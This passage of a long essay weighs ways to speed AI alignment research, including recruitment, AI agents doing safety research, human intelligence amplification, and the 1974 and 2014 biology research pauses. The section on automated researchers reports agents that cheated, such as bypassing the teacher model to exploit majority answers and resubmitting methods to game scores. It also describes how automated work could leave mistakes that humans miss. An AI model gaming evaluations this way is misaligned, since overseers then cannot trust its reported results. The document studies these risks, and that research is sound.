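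Benson-Tilsen's point that extra people barely speed up sequential progress supplies that missing premise. He also argued that many newcomers to AI research think alike and mostly extend or apply existing ideas, which is nearly the opposite of Soares's complaint about alignment. Newcomers who choose very different directions can't build on each other's work, but if they all choose the same direction, they explore little that is new. A field could have both problems if a few leaders pursue directions that are too different and many followers pursue ones that are too similar.

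Supporters of recruitment argue that the field has hardly tried to solve the problem. Ten years before the first large recruitment efforts, perhaps five people worked on technical safety full-time, so slow progress shows little about what thousands could do. More people would also try more approaches, which would improve the chance that one of them is right. Critics answer that nobody yet knows how to organise 10,000 people around a problem this poorly defined. They expect a large field to reward work whose results are easy to count, and they say that some of the best researchers already spend much of their time on newcomers. In a debate during the boom of 2022, an optimist pointed to the many new research groups, and a critic replied that almost all of them were pursuing ideas at least five years old.

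Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the reverse of Soares's situation in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where they say alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. They are mostly thinking of experiments on existing models, where one person can test an idea without waiting for anyone else, while Soares is thinking of the search for a basic approach that would still work on a superintelligence. More people clearly help with experiments, but whether that matters for the outcome depends on whether enough experiments can lead to the basic approach, which Leike and Benson-Tilsen disagree about.

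### Evidence from other sciences

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes many papers a year, its most-cited works tend to stay the same. New papers have trouble getting read or cited unless they refer to work that is already famous, and few displace it. This may be because readers with too much to read fall back on well-known work.

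The pattern could also come from how fields develop over time. In a supplement, Chu and Evans note that a young field may try many directions, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it, which would make its size a result of agreement. Citations also measure attention, and a field's classics may keep being cited because they are correct. For alignment, the finding is mostly a warning about the future, since about a thousand people is small for a scientific field. But the fellowships could produce something similar sooner if every cohort learns from the same few supervisors.

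After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 300 very able Soviet mathematicians settled in the United States. The two countries had specialised in different branches of mathematics during decades of separation, so George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) could compare Americans who worked in the newcomers' branches with those who didn't. Americans in the newcomers' branches published less afterwards, wrote fewer outstanding papers and more often moved to less prestigious universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

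Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) found a much better result when they studied chemists who fled Nazi Germany. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the refugees' fields compared with the fields of other German chemists. The increase came from new people the refugees drew into their fields, not from existing inventors becoming more productive.

The difference may come from how much room each field had to grow. American mathematics in the 1990s had a nearly fixed number of university posts and journal pages, so newcomers displaced others, while American chemistry could expand and had industrial employers. Alignment looks more like chemistry in its growing funding, but more like mathematics in its supply of supervisors, which isn't growing. If so, a newcomer who can start or supervise a line of work is worth far more than one who needs a supervisor. Neither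 study is enough to settle this for a field without agreed standards of success. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* concludes that the best way to grow a new field is still unclear.

The Polymath Project tested whether a hard problem could be solved by letting anyone work on it. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics, and to post even half-formed ideas. Twenty-seven people wrote about 800 substantive comments in 37 days, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. Few people were able to contribute, however, and even fewer did most of the work.

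A later Polymath project shows that a crowd helps most by improving a method somebody has already found. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by no more than 70 million. Polymath participants improved the steps of the proof and brought the number down to 4,680. Then James Maynard, working alone, found a different method that gave 600, and the group used it to reach 246. Participants could check at any moment whether a proposed improvement was correct, which people working on alignment often can't do. Some writers have proposed splitting alignment into precise mathematical questions so that many outsiders could help, but choosing the right split may be the hardest part of the problem.

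### AI systems that do safety research

AI is the newest source of effort. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The team later disbanded, but by late 2026 AI systems could do some alignment research.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. Scores range from 0, where the stronger model does no better than its teacher, to 1, where it does as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers spent seven days adapting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing results on a forum, worked for five more days and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

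The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when the researchers used it to train a full-sized commercial model, they found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic suggests that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. The agents also tried to cheat. On mathematics problems, one bypassed the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer, which was usually right. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

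*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults in AI models that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each fault, five AI agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing ways to retrain a small model, testing them and sharing the results. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and also worked on larger models.

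Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for dividing the work. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

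These experiments also bear on whether adding researchers leads to more progress. In the first, agents with no assigned starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress than agents that were each given their own direction, even a vague one. In the second, removing the forum reduced the gain on flattery from about 23% of the possible improvement to 17%, though this was a single run. So agents did better when they started in different directions and could use each other's results. Soares's leaders start in different directions but can't use each other's results, possibly because they have no common score for judging whose idea is working.

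In another trial, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct the same ten faults in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, Sonnet had raised that version's score on an alignment test to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. This trial is closer to the situation near the end of AI development, when each model may help align a stronger successor. But the gap in capability between the two models was small, and the test covered only the ten chosen faults.

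Larsen and colleagues valued a delay near the end partly because of AI assistants, and these experiments give some idea of what such help costs. The agents in the second study cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding training, while the human researchers received $150. A company that paused could also give its agents chips it would otherwise have used for training. Agents also finish some sequential work faster, because they can start each experiment as soon as the last one ends.

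That advantage shrinks for harder problems. Each method in the second study needed only half an hour of training, but Chen and colleagues point out that more serious faults may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, which would make each experiment take much longer. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Trusting the work

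More effort helps only if somebody can tell good results from bad ones. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, making a particular system more aligned, and working out what alignment means and how to measure it. AI is most ready to run experiments. The third type, conceptual work, is harder to automate because there is no clear signal of progress. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) makes a similar division and expects that handing measurable tasks to AI will free people to decide what is worth measuring.

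*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how using AI agents for alignment research could fail even if the agents don't want to deceive anyone. A company can't release its next model to find out whether it is safe, so it has to use indirect tests to estimate how likely the model is to be safe. People are bad at judging how much such tests show. Agents trained to produce work that people approve of will learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so their remaining mistakes will be ones that people miss.

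Evidence from many studies is also hard to combine. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that all five pass it is about 0.03% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they all share the same blind spot. Copies of one AI model share their training and are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand studies by such agents may contain much less evidence than a thousand studies by different people. Soares's independent-minded researchers are slow, but they are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason.

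Other sciences correct their mistakes over time because wrong ideas eventually fail in public. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, since one overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system. During a pause, bad automated research could waste the time or, worse, lead the company to believe it can safely end the pause too early.

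Cheating is the easiest part to check so far. Chen and colleagues confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the methods the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the researchers knew what kind of cheating to look for. Anthropic suggests that checking results may replace having ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. If that happens, the field will need people with enough experience to find the flaw in a convincing argument, and they take longer to train than people who can run experiments.

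### Help that reaches capability research

Some recruits end up making AI more powerful. Clay, replying to a question about his data, estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellowship alumni, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. Not all of them will be doing capability research, and some would have joined those companies without a fellowship.

Judged by headcount alone, 30 more capabilities researchers would do little damage. A 2022 guess put the number of people working on capabilities at about 30,000, so another 30 would speed up progress by one part in a thousand. Each year they worked would bring AGI forward by about nine hours, and a field of 600 safety researchers would lose about 0.6 researcher-years. The roughly 500 alumni still in AI safety would supply about 500 researcher-years in the same year. The damage could be much greater if one of the 30 has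 an important idea or founds a company, as people worried about AI risk have done before.

Ideas and tools move between capability and alignment research more easily than people do. Cotton-Barratt notes that an AI able to run alignment experiments has almost the same skills as one able to run capability experiments. He therefore sees little reason for safety researchers to speed up this kind of automation, since companies will build it anyway. He would rather safety researchers worked on better measures of alignment, which the AI agents will need and companies are less likely to develop on their own.

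The funding also depends on progress in AI capabilities. Tallinn is a large shareholder in Anthropic, and the co-founders' pledges are worth billions only while investors expect the company to keep making its models more powerful. A long pause could lower that value, leaving less money to pay researchers during the pause.

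## Raising human intelligence to get more capable researchers

More researchers may not be enough if the core of alignment is too hard for anyone now alive. Some people who think it is too hard want to delay AGI and use the time for human intelligence amplification, which means raising the intelligence of living adults or future children, so that much more capable people can work on the problem. Its supporters include Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it the most promising of several things humanity could try after shutting down frontier AI development.

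More capable people might help even if they never solved alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares's appeal for collaborators, suggests that such people could design better treaties and institutions. In the comments on the 2026 post *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen said he was unsure whether they were more likely to solve alignment or to make the world safe some other way.

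### How it would work

Benson-Tilsen's 2024 survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, covers brain implants, transplanted neurons and gene editing in adults, but he expects the best results from choosing or editing the genes of future children. Researchers can find which genetic variants go with a higher IQ by comparing the genes and test scores of living people. A clinic could then select or edit cells over several rounds until one carried many of those variants, and grow an embryo from it.

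The survey cites a genetic score that explains about 12% of the variation in IQ, which makes the correlation between the score and IQ roughly a third. Using selection to raise the score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. The average child of average parents would then have an IQ of 150. If these children still varied as much as other people do, about one in 20 would reach 175, a level that roughly one person in a million reaches today. Benson-Tilsen now wants parents to be able to choose an expected IQ of about 175. In 2024 he was aiming for about 205, a level we wouldn't expect anyone alive to reach.

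Nobody can do this yet. Before a cell can develop into a healthy baby, its DNA needs the right chemical marks to control which genes are active. Scientists don't fully know what those marks should be or how to produce them in a lab-grown cell. The 50-point figure also assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up. In the comments on *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen cited data showing no visible departure from this up to about two standard deviations above the average, but the plan would go well beyond that.

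### Benson-Tilsen's argument

Benson-Tilsen set out his case in *HIA and X-risk part 1* in November 2025. He admits that part of his reason is that Yudkowsky recommends the idea, which gives other people little to assess. He then applies the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to check whether people favour the present state of things only because they are used to it. His version has three lines:

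1. Would making people less intelligent lower the risk of extinction? No.
2. Is the present level of intelligence likely to be the best one? Not very.
3. So raising it would probably lower the risk.

He acknowledges that this isn't really a proof. The first answer is doubtful, particularly for someone who thinks AGI would kill everyone. A less able humanity would be worse at alignment, but it might take centuries longer to build AGI, or never manage it.

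Even if both answers are right, they don't justify every size of increase. If the risk falls as intelligence rises towards some ideal level and then climbs again, the two answers show only that the ideal is higher than the present level. Five extra points would probably help, but 50 could overshoot. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), which collects the arguments against his own plan, raises a related objection. Laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in ability could leave regulators unable to keep up.

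He next argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Similarly, building an AI that causes havoc takes less understanding than building one that reliably helps people. So if humanity is short of ideas, extra intelligence should help good outcomes more than bad ones.

The premise seems right, but the bad outcome may still come first. Suppose a dangerous AGI needs ten more major ideas, a safe one needs those ten and another 20, and people have one such idea a year. The dangerous AGI becomes possible in ten years and the safe one in 30. If more capable researchers double the rate, these become five years and 15. The dangerous AGI still comes first, and sooner than before, but a ban on building it would have to last only ten years from that point instead of 20. More intelligence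 therefore makes it easier to sustain a ban for long enough, but a ban is still needed. *HIA and X-risk part 2* also accepts that if alignment and capability research sped up equally, alignment would still lose the race.

Benson-Tilsen's third argument starts from his view that alignment allows only one attempt, so people have to solve it through theory. Getting a theory right before testing it depends heavily on ability. People who only want a powerful AI need that ability less, because they can build one, watch it fail and try again, as long as the failures are small.

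Yudkowsky and Soares add that researchers must be able to tell when they have found the answer. Alchemists were often sure they knew how to make gold. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice and correct for their own wishful thinking. They point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from fairly little evidence, long before satellite clocks showed its effects.

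Einstein's success shows that people can sometimes do this, but we can't infer from it how often equally gifted people have been just as confident and wrong, and those people are easier to forget. The argument also matters less if Leike is right that researchers don't have to succeed on the first try, because experiments could then make up for a shortage of genius.

### What the new researchers might do instead

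*HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that anyone could use the technology, because limiting it to people of good character would be largely unworkable and hard to justify. Some of the children would therefore grow up to do capability research, which pays well and suits people who like technical puzzles.

Capability research may also make better use of more capable researchers than alignment research does. A new training method can work with many existing models, and an experiment soon shows whether it helps. Progress in alignment often means discovering that a type of solution can't work. Other people have to learn this before they can contribute, and it doesn't lead as quickly to further ideas. Benson-Tilsen thinks that capability research can also gain from people who are only somewhat cleverer, while alignment gains mostly from the extremely clever. This is a reason to worry about the early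 years of intelligence enhancement, when its effects will probably be modest.

A ban on large training runs would not fully solve this. Governments can find and regulate big data centres, but people can do theoretical work on AGI with ordinary computers. Such work depends more on difficult ideas than on money, so gifted people might speed it up the most.

In reply, Benson-Tilsen argues that smarter capability researchers would find it easier to see the danger and harder to dismiss warnings from many people who were obviously smarter than they were. The evidence so far is not encouraging. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that millions of people have an IQ above 145, and noted that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. A commenter on *FAQ* said that earlier attempts to bring more gifted people into discussions of AGI had sped up progress in AI capabilities.

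Neither comment is decisive, because most people with high IQs have never studied AI risk, and the proposed children would be much more capable than most of them. But the comments are a reason not to assume that good judgement comes with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen called the first commenter's point a good question. He still expected amplification to be very valuable, but thought the point made it more important to influence other traits too, for example through good parenting.

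### Values and access

Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", because even the cleverest people share everyone else's basic motives. They expect any remaining problems to be manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution. Choosing altruistic people is much easier with adults than with embryos, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic. An institution could wait until the children grew up and hire only the kindest, but it couldn't stop the others from working for its rivals.

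Beren Millidge argues in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. Developers can copy an AI, stop it, inspect its internal workings and retrain it, but they can do none of this to a person. An experiment on how genes affect character takes about 20 years. We also know that people want power and status, and that power tends to corrupt them.

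Millidge considers a much larger programme, with IQs of 300 or more. He calculates that $1 trillion a year could pay for ten million enhanced children at $100,000 each. Everyone else would soon depend on such people. Benson-Tilsen wants to stay close to the existing human range and have the children grow up in ordinary families in many places. That weakens the comparison with an alien superintelligence, but the children's values could still differ from other people's. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he suggests that the first parents to use a controversial technology may be unusually reckless, or may want to enlist their children in a cause. Children who meet hostility may become antisocial. And if the method raises only what IQ tests measure, it could produce people who are more capable but have no more wisdom or self-control.

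Access would probably be unequal at first, because the treatment would be expensive and genetic scores work less well for ancestry groups that researchers have studied less. A critic in the comments on *New cause area* warned that people who see others as genetically inferior tend to mistreat them, and that inventors don't decide how societies use their technology. Other critics regard the project as a revival of eugenics. Benson-Tilsen answers that parents rather than the state would choose, that the technology should become cheap and widely available, and that the children would vary too much to form a distinct class. He can work towards these conditions but can't guarantee them.

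The children can't agree to any of this in advance, and they may not want to work on alignment. Benson-Tilsen accepts that they should do as they like. If one child in 20 reached an IQ of 175, and one in 100 of those chose to work on alignment, producing 100 such researchers would take 200,000 births.

### The dates

Benson-Tilsen guessed in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, early in 2026, that $200 million to $1 billion might produce a strong method within five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036. A child born a year later would need about 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher, so the first such researchers would start work between 2052 and 2062. Benson-Tilsen prefers 15 to 20 years, because von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. That would bring the dates forward by five years.

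The more capable researchers would then have to solve the problem. In a 2022 model, Benson-Tilsen assumed that alignment would take ten consecutive stages of research, averaging two years each. This adds 20 years, so the work would finish between about 2072 and 2082. Millidge allows 15 to 30 years to develop and deploy the technology and another 20 for the children to grow up, and puts the total at 40 to 50 years or more. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guessed that developing the method alone would take about 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood safely before anyone tried larger changes.

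Most forecasts have AGI arriving long before enhanced children could become researchers. Even if it arrives in 2037, the latest year in the range Larsen and colleagues gave, the oldest enhanced child will be about five. The AI Futures Project's more recent forecasts tend to be earlier. Benson-Tilsen largely accepts that such children can't help if AGI arrives within 15 years.

He replies that nobody should be very confident that it will. He thinks current models get most of their abilities from copying human work, and that they may still lack ideas needed for AGI. A commenter on *FAQ* objected that recent models had discovered new theorems and security flaws. Benson-Tilsen answered that he had never expressed much doubt about AI proving theorems or hacking computers.

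If AGI may come late, having the method sooner is still useful. In the 2022 model, with a hazard of 5% a year until the enhanced researchers finish, having the method in five years instead of ten lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points. That is a large benefit for the whole world, but the plan's chance of success only rises from about 8% to about 10%.

A pause can change this much more than faster biology can. Suppose the method is ready in five years, the pause starts now and removes all risk while it lasts, and the yearly risk then returns to its old level. The chances that the enhanced researchers finish before AGI arrives are:

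| Length of pause | Yearly risk of 5% | Yearly risk of 10% |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| Six months | 11% | 1% |
| 20 years | 29% | 9% |
| 40 years | 78% | 64% |

A six-month pause barely matters when the work takes about 45 years. Even a 20-year pause would end before the first enhanced children grew up. The figures are also optimistic, because they assume the researchers will always succeed given enough time.

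A real ban would probably not stop all AI development. If it lasted indefinitely but only cut the yearly risk from 5% to 2.5%, the researchers would have about a 32% chance of finishing first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists cognitive enhancement among the things that could reduce AI risk, and war and a build-up of unused computing power among those that could increase it. War and such a build-up both become more likely over several decades, and governments would have to keep an agreement in force throughout. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the plan depends on stopping AI development first, and they say the researchers might need decades.

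Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. According to a commenter on *FAQ*, Yudkowsky has favoured adult gene therapy for this reason. But Benson-Tilsen estimates in his survey that adult gene editing could probably raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, partly because many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults. Brain implants would probably need more than a million connections to make a major difference, and those available in 2024 had fewer than 10,000. Benson-Tilsen thinks adult methods could take decades too, because he expects them to require a long series of slow experiments.

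One possible benefit could come sooner. Benson-Tilsen argues that people would have less reason to gamble on AGI if they could see a safe way to speed up progress in science and medicine. A commenter on *New cause area* doubted this, because companies expect AGI to be cheaper than human geniuses and to arrive much earlier. Benson-Tilsen admitted he was unsure how large the effect would be.

Enhancing researchers is also only one way to use a long delay. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that if AGI comes in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, the world gains 8 to 18 more years of progress in science and philosophy, perhaps with help from AI. Enhanced researchers would therefore be most likely to arrive in time if AGI came late, when other people would also have had longer to prepare. In *If somehow international cooperation gives us a pause on going full AGI*, a debate about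 how to use a pause, one participant preferred preparing AI systems to safely take over most alignment work, because genetic methods are slow and politically difficult. Another replied that AI companies would already spend heavily on that, so a little extra money could achieve more in genetic research.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject using AI to solve alignment because they think an AI able to do so would already be dangerous, and that people would have no reliable way to check its answer. If they are wrong, existing AI systems could make useful progress during a pause of a few years, which is too short for enhanced children to grow up and become researchers.

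## Two research pauses in biology, 1974 and 2014

Most of the delays discussed so far are only proposals, but biology has had two real ones. In 1974, molecular biologists agreed to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. That pause lasted seven months and led to rules that American laboratories still follow. In 2014, the US government stopped paying for experiments that could make three kinds of virus more dangerous. That pause lasted more than three years, and biologists still disagree about whether such experiments are worth the risk.

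### The Berg letter

By 1973, researchers could join DNA from two species and have bacteria copy the result. Nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could give people cancer. This was a practical worry because most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. After scientists at a conference raised concerns, the president of the National Academy of Sciences turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Berg had already postponed one such experiment of his own after a colleague objected.

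Berg gathered a small group in April 1974, and eleven people signed the resulting letter. In *Science* on 26 July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers to hold off on some recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the pause covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other recombinant DNA work could continue, so the pause was narrower than some later accounts suggest.

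The signatories were giving up work of their own, so other biologists couldn't easily dismiss them as outsiders with nothing to lose. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique the year before, both signed, and the letter's notes cite unpublished results from three of the signatories.

Many disagreed, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no breach came to light. Researchers had little to gain by cheating, since the wait was short and publishing a forbidden result would have exposed them. The first well-known breach of the later rules came in 1977, after companies had entered the field. A university team racing to isolate an insulin gene used material that the government had not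 yet approved.

### What the biologists did with seven months

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. *Time* counted 134 scientists, and the National Library of Medicine about 150. Lawyers and journalists also attended. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records that two public funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, paid for the project.

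The extra effort was small. If 150 people spent four days there, that comes to 600 working days, or about two and a half researcher-years. The organisers and their committees put in more time, but seven months was too short for much research into the hazards. The pause was useful mainly because it brought many of the people who could do the experiments into one room, where they had to agree on something before they could restart.

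The participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory. For riskier ones, they would need more secure facilities and organisms too weak to survive outside them, and they would hold off on a few of the most dangerous. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the meeting as contentious and gruelling. Some participants wanted no rules at all, but lawyers helped the group reach agreement by warning participants that they might be personally liable for an accident.

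Most of the postponed work could then resume on these provisional terms. The NIH issued permanent guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. They set four levels of physical containment and required each institution to have a committee to review experiments. They were a condition of NIH funding rather than a law, so they did not bind private companies.

The scientists at Asilomar had too little data to tell how dangerous the research was, so they agreed on how careful to be while they collected some. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic. Government scientists then tested one of the feared cases by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than as a normal virus. The NIH began to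 relax its guidelines in 1978 and continued over the next few years, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

Factors other than the evidence influenced that decision. The historian Susan Wright has argued that commercial interests and the threat of legislation affected how scientists and officials read the results, and that both groups concentrated on epidemics and gave too little attention to risks to laboratory workers. Nearly fifty years of use without a known epidemic have since made the relaxation look sound.

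Researchers got most of their evidence after the pause, by doing the work under controlled conditions, so a five-year ban would have delayed the experiments that eventually removed most of the worry. This fits Leike's view that researchers learn by working with the thing they fear, though learning that way depended on mistakes being small enough to survive.

The pause also did very little harm. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) acknowledges that the new techniques had no practical application yet, so no patient lost a treatment. The pause mostly affected the scientists who had to wait, some of whom had asked for it. It may also have slightly delayed the benefits of the research. Human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982, and even if the pause delayed it by the full seven months, people with diabetes could use animal insulin in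 the meantime. The strict early guidelines probably did more harm than the pause, because secure laboratories were scarce.

### Who and what Asilomar left out

People have held up Asilomar as a model of responsible science ever since, and others have objected to it for almost as long. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* says the meeting's broader implications remain controversial. *The Scientist* calls the participants an elite group of scientists, policymakers and journalists. Laboratory technicians, who would have been among the first to fall ill, had no real part in the decision, nor did people living near the laboratories.

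A defender could say that a larger meeting would have taken longer and might have ended in a ban. Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, provide some evidence on this. In the summer of 1976, the city council stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, even though the new NIH guidelines allowed them. It appointed a panel of local residents, none of them molecular biologists, who heard from both sides for several months and recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

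Cambridge is one city with two major universities, so it isn't representative, and other towns might have decided differently. But its case suggests that including the public would have delayed research by months rather than years, that ordinary people could follow the argument, and that excluding them didn't avoid the delay, since the dispute reached the city council anyway.

The other complaint is that the organisers concentrated on accidents and left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. This narrower focus made agreement possible in four days, because biologists could work out how to contain a bacterium but had no special authority on whether parents should be able to alter their children's genes.

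The narrow agenda was reasonable for a short meeting, but it was harmful to treat the result as though it had dealt with the dangers of genetic engineering in general. The Asilomar rules were mostly about keeping organisms inside the laboratory. They were much less useful when researchers began deliberately making viruses more dangerous, and when critics asked whether anyone should do such experiments or publish the results at all.

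### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research, as the term is used here, alters a virus or other pathogen in ways that make it more harmful or better at spreading. Its supporters hope to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, and to prepare vaccines and treatments. Its opponents fear that an altered virus could escape, or that someone could use the published results to make a weapon.

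The dispute became public in late 2011, after two research groups made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. A year-long moratorium on H5N1 research followed, as Akst notes in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Like the 1974 pause, it was voluntary. Flu researchers spent much of the year explaining why the work was worthwhile, but their critics were no more convinced when it resumed.

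In 2014, US government laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to live anthrax. None of them involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made official safety assurances harder to believe. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* gives the accidents as the reason for reconsidering the risks.

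On 17 October, the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would stop new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. Many were surprised and unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, but the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the announcement "really excellent news".

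The pause at first affected 21 projects. The NIH later let ten continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. If the other eleven would otherwise have run for the whole 38 months, about 35 project-years of work were lost, plus whatever the exempted projects lost while they waited. Most of the researchers affected were virologists who had not asked for a pause and did not think they needed one. Younger researchers had the most to lose, because three years without results can end a career. The public may also have lost some knowledge about flu, but the two sides disagreed about how much that knowledge was worth.

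The government wanted to use the pause to assess the risks and benefits of the research and write a new policy. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that the government expected to finish in 2015. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, was due to start on its recommendations five days after the announcement, and the National Research Council organised public consultations. The NIH also commissioned a risk-benefit assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific and an ethical analysis from a philosopher. So the pause brought in new people, including some from outside virology.

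Gryphon's report ran to about a thousand pages. It estimated how much riskier an altered virus would be than an unaltered one, but it described most of the benefits in words, so readers could not compare the two numerically. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson complains that the assessment came only after the controversy had started, dealt mainly with the risks and never weighed them against the supposed benefits. He has opposed such research for years and thinks the benefits were imaginary, but he is right that the assessment never fully compared the two.

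The advisory board finished its recommendations in May 2016, concluding that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The government then took 19 months to turn the advice into a working policy, so half of the pause came after the board had finished.

### A procedure instead of an answer

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework for reviewing such projects. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) explains that an independent panel would judge the safety, ethics, risks and benefits of each proposal before the department considered it. The framework covered any germ likely to spread widely and cause severe disease after enhancement, whereas the pause had covered only three kinds of virus.

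This was a modest improvement on having no special review. In Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH director Francis Collins says the new policy was not a significant shift, since his agency had kept assessing and funding some of these experiments during the pause. A molecular biologist told the magazine he was still not persuaded that the work would do more good than harm. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, some researchers were relieved, but experts pointed out that the framework did not settle how to publish the results responsibly.

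The dispute continued partly because the panel reviewed projects in private. In 2019 the public learned that it had approved two bird-flu projects similar to those that had caused the original controversy. The government had not announced the approvals and wouldn't publish the reviewers' reasons. Critics who had spent three years asking for a public weighing of risks and benefits couldn't tell whether the panel had weighed them.

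Some people suspected that the COVID-19 virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, that had received American money. Scientists and intelligence agencies have not agreed on its origin. After 2020 the argument, which had mainly been about a few flu experiments, became part of a much larger political fight about who was to blame for the pandemic.

### The suspensions of 2025 and the ban of 2026

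In May 2024, the US government published a new policy on risky biological research, to take effect a year later, and universities prepared for it. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which described existing oversight of dangerous gain-of-function research as insufficient. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

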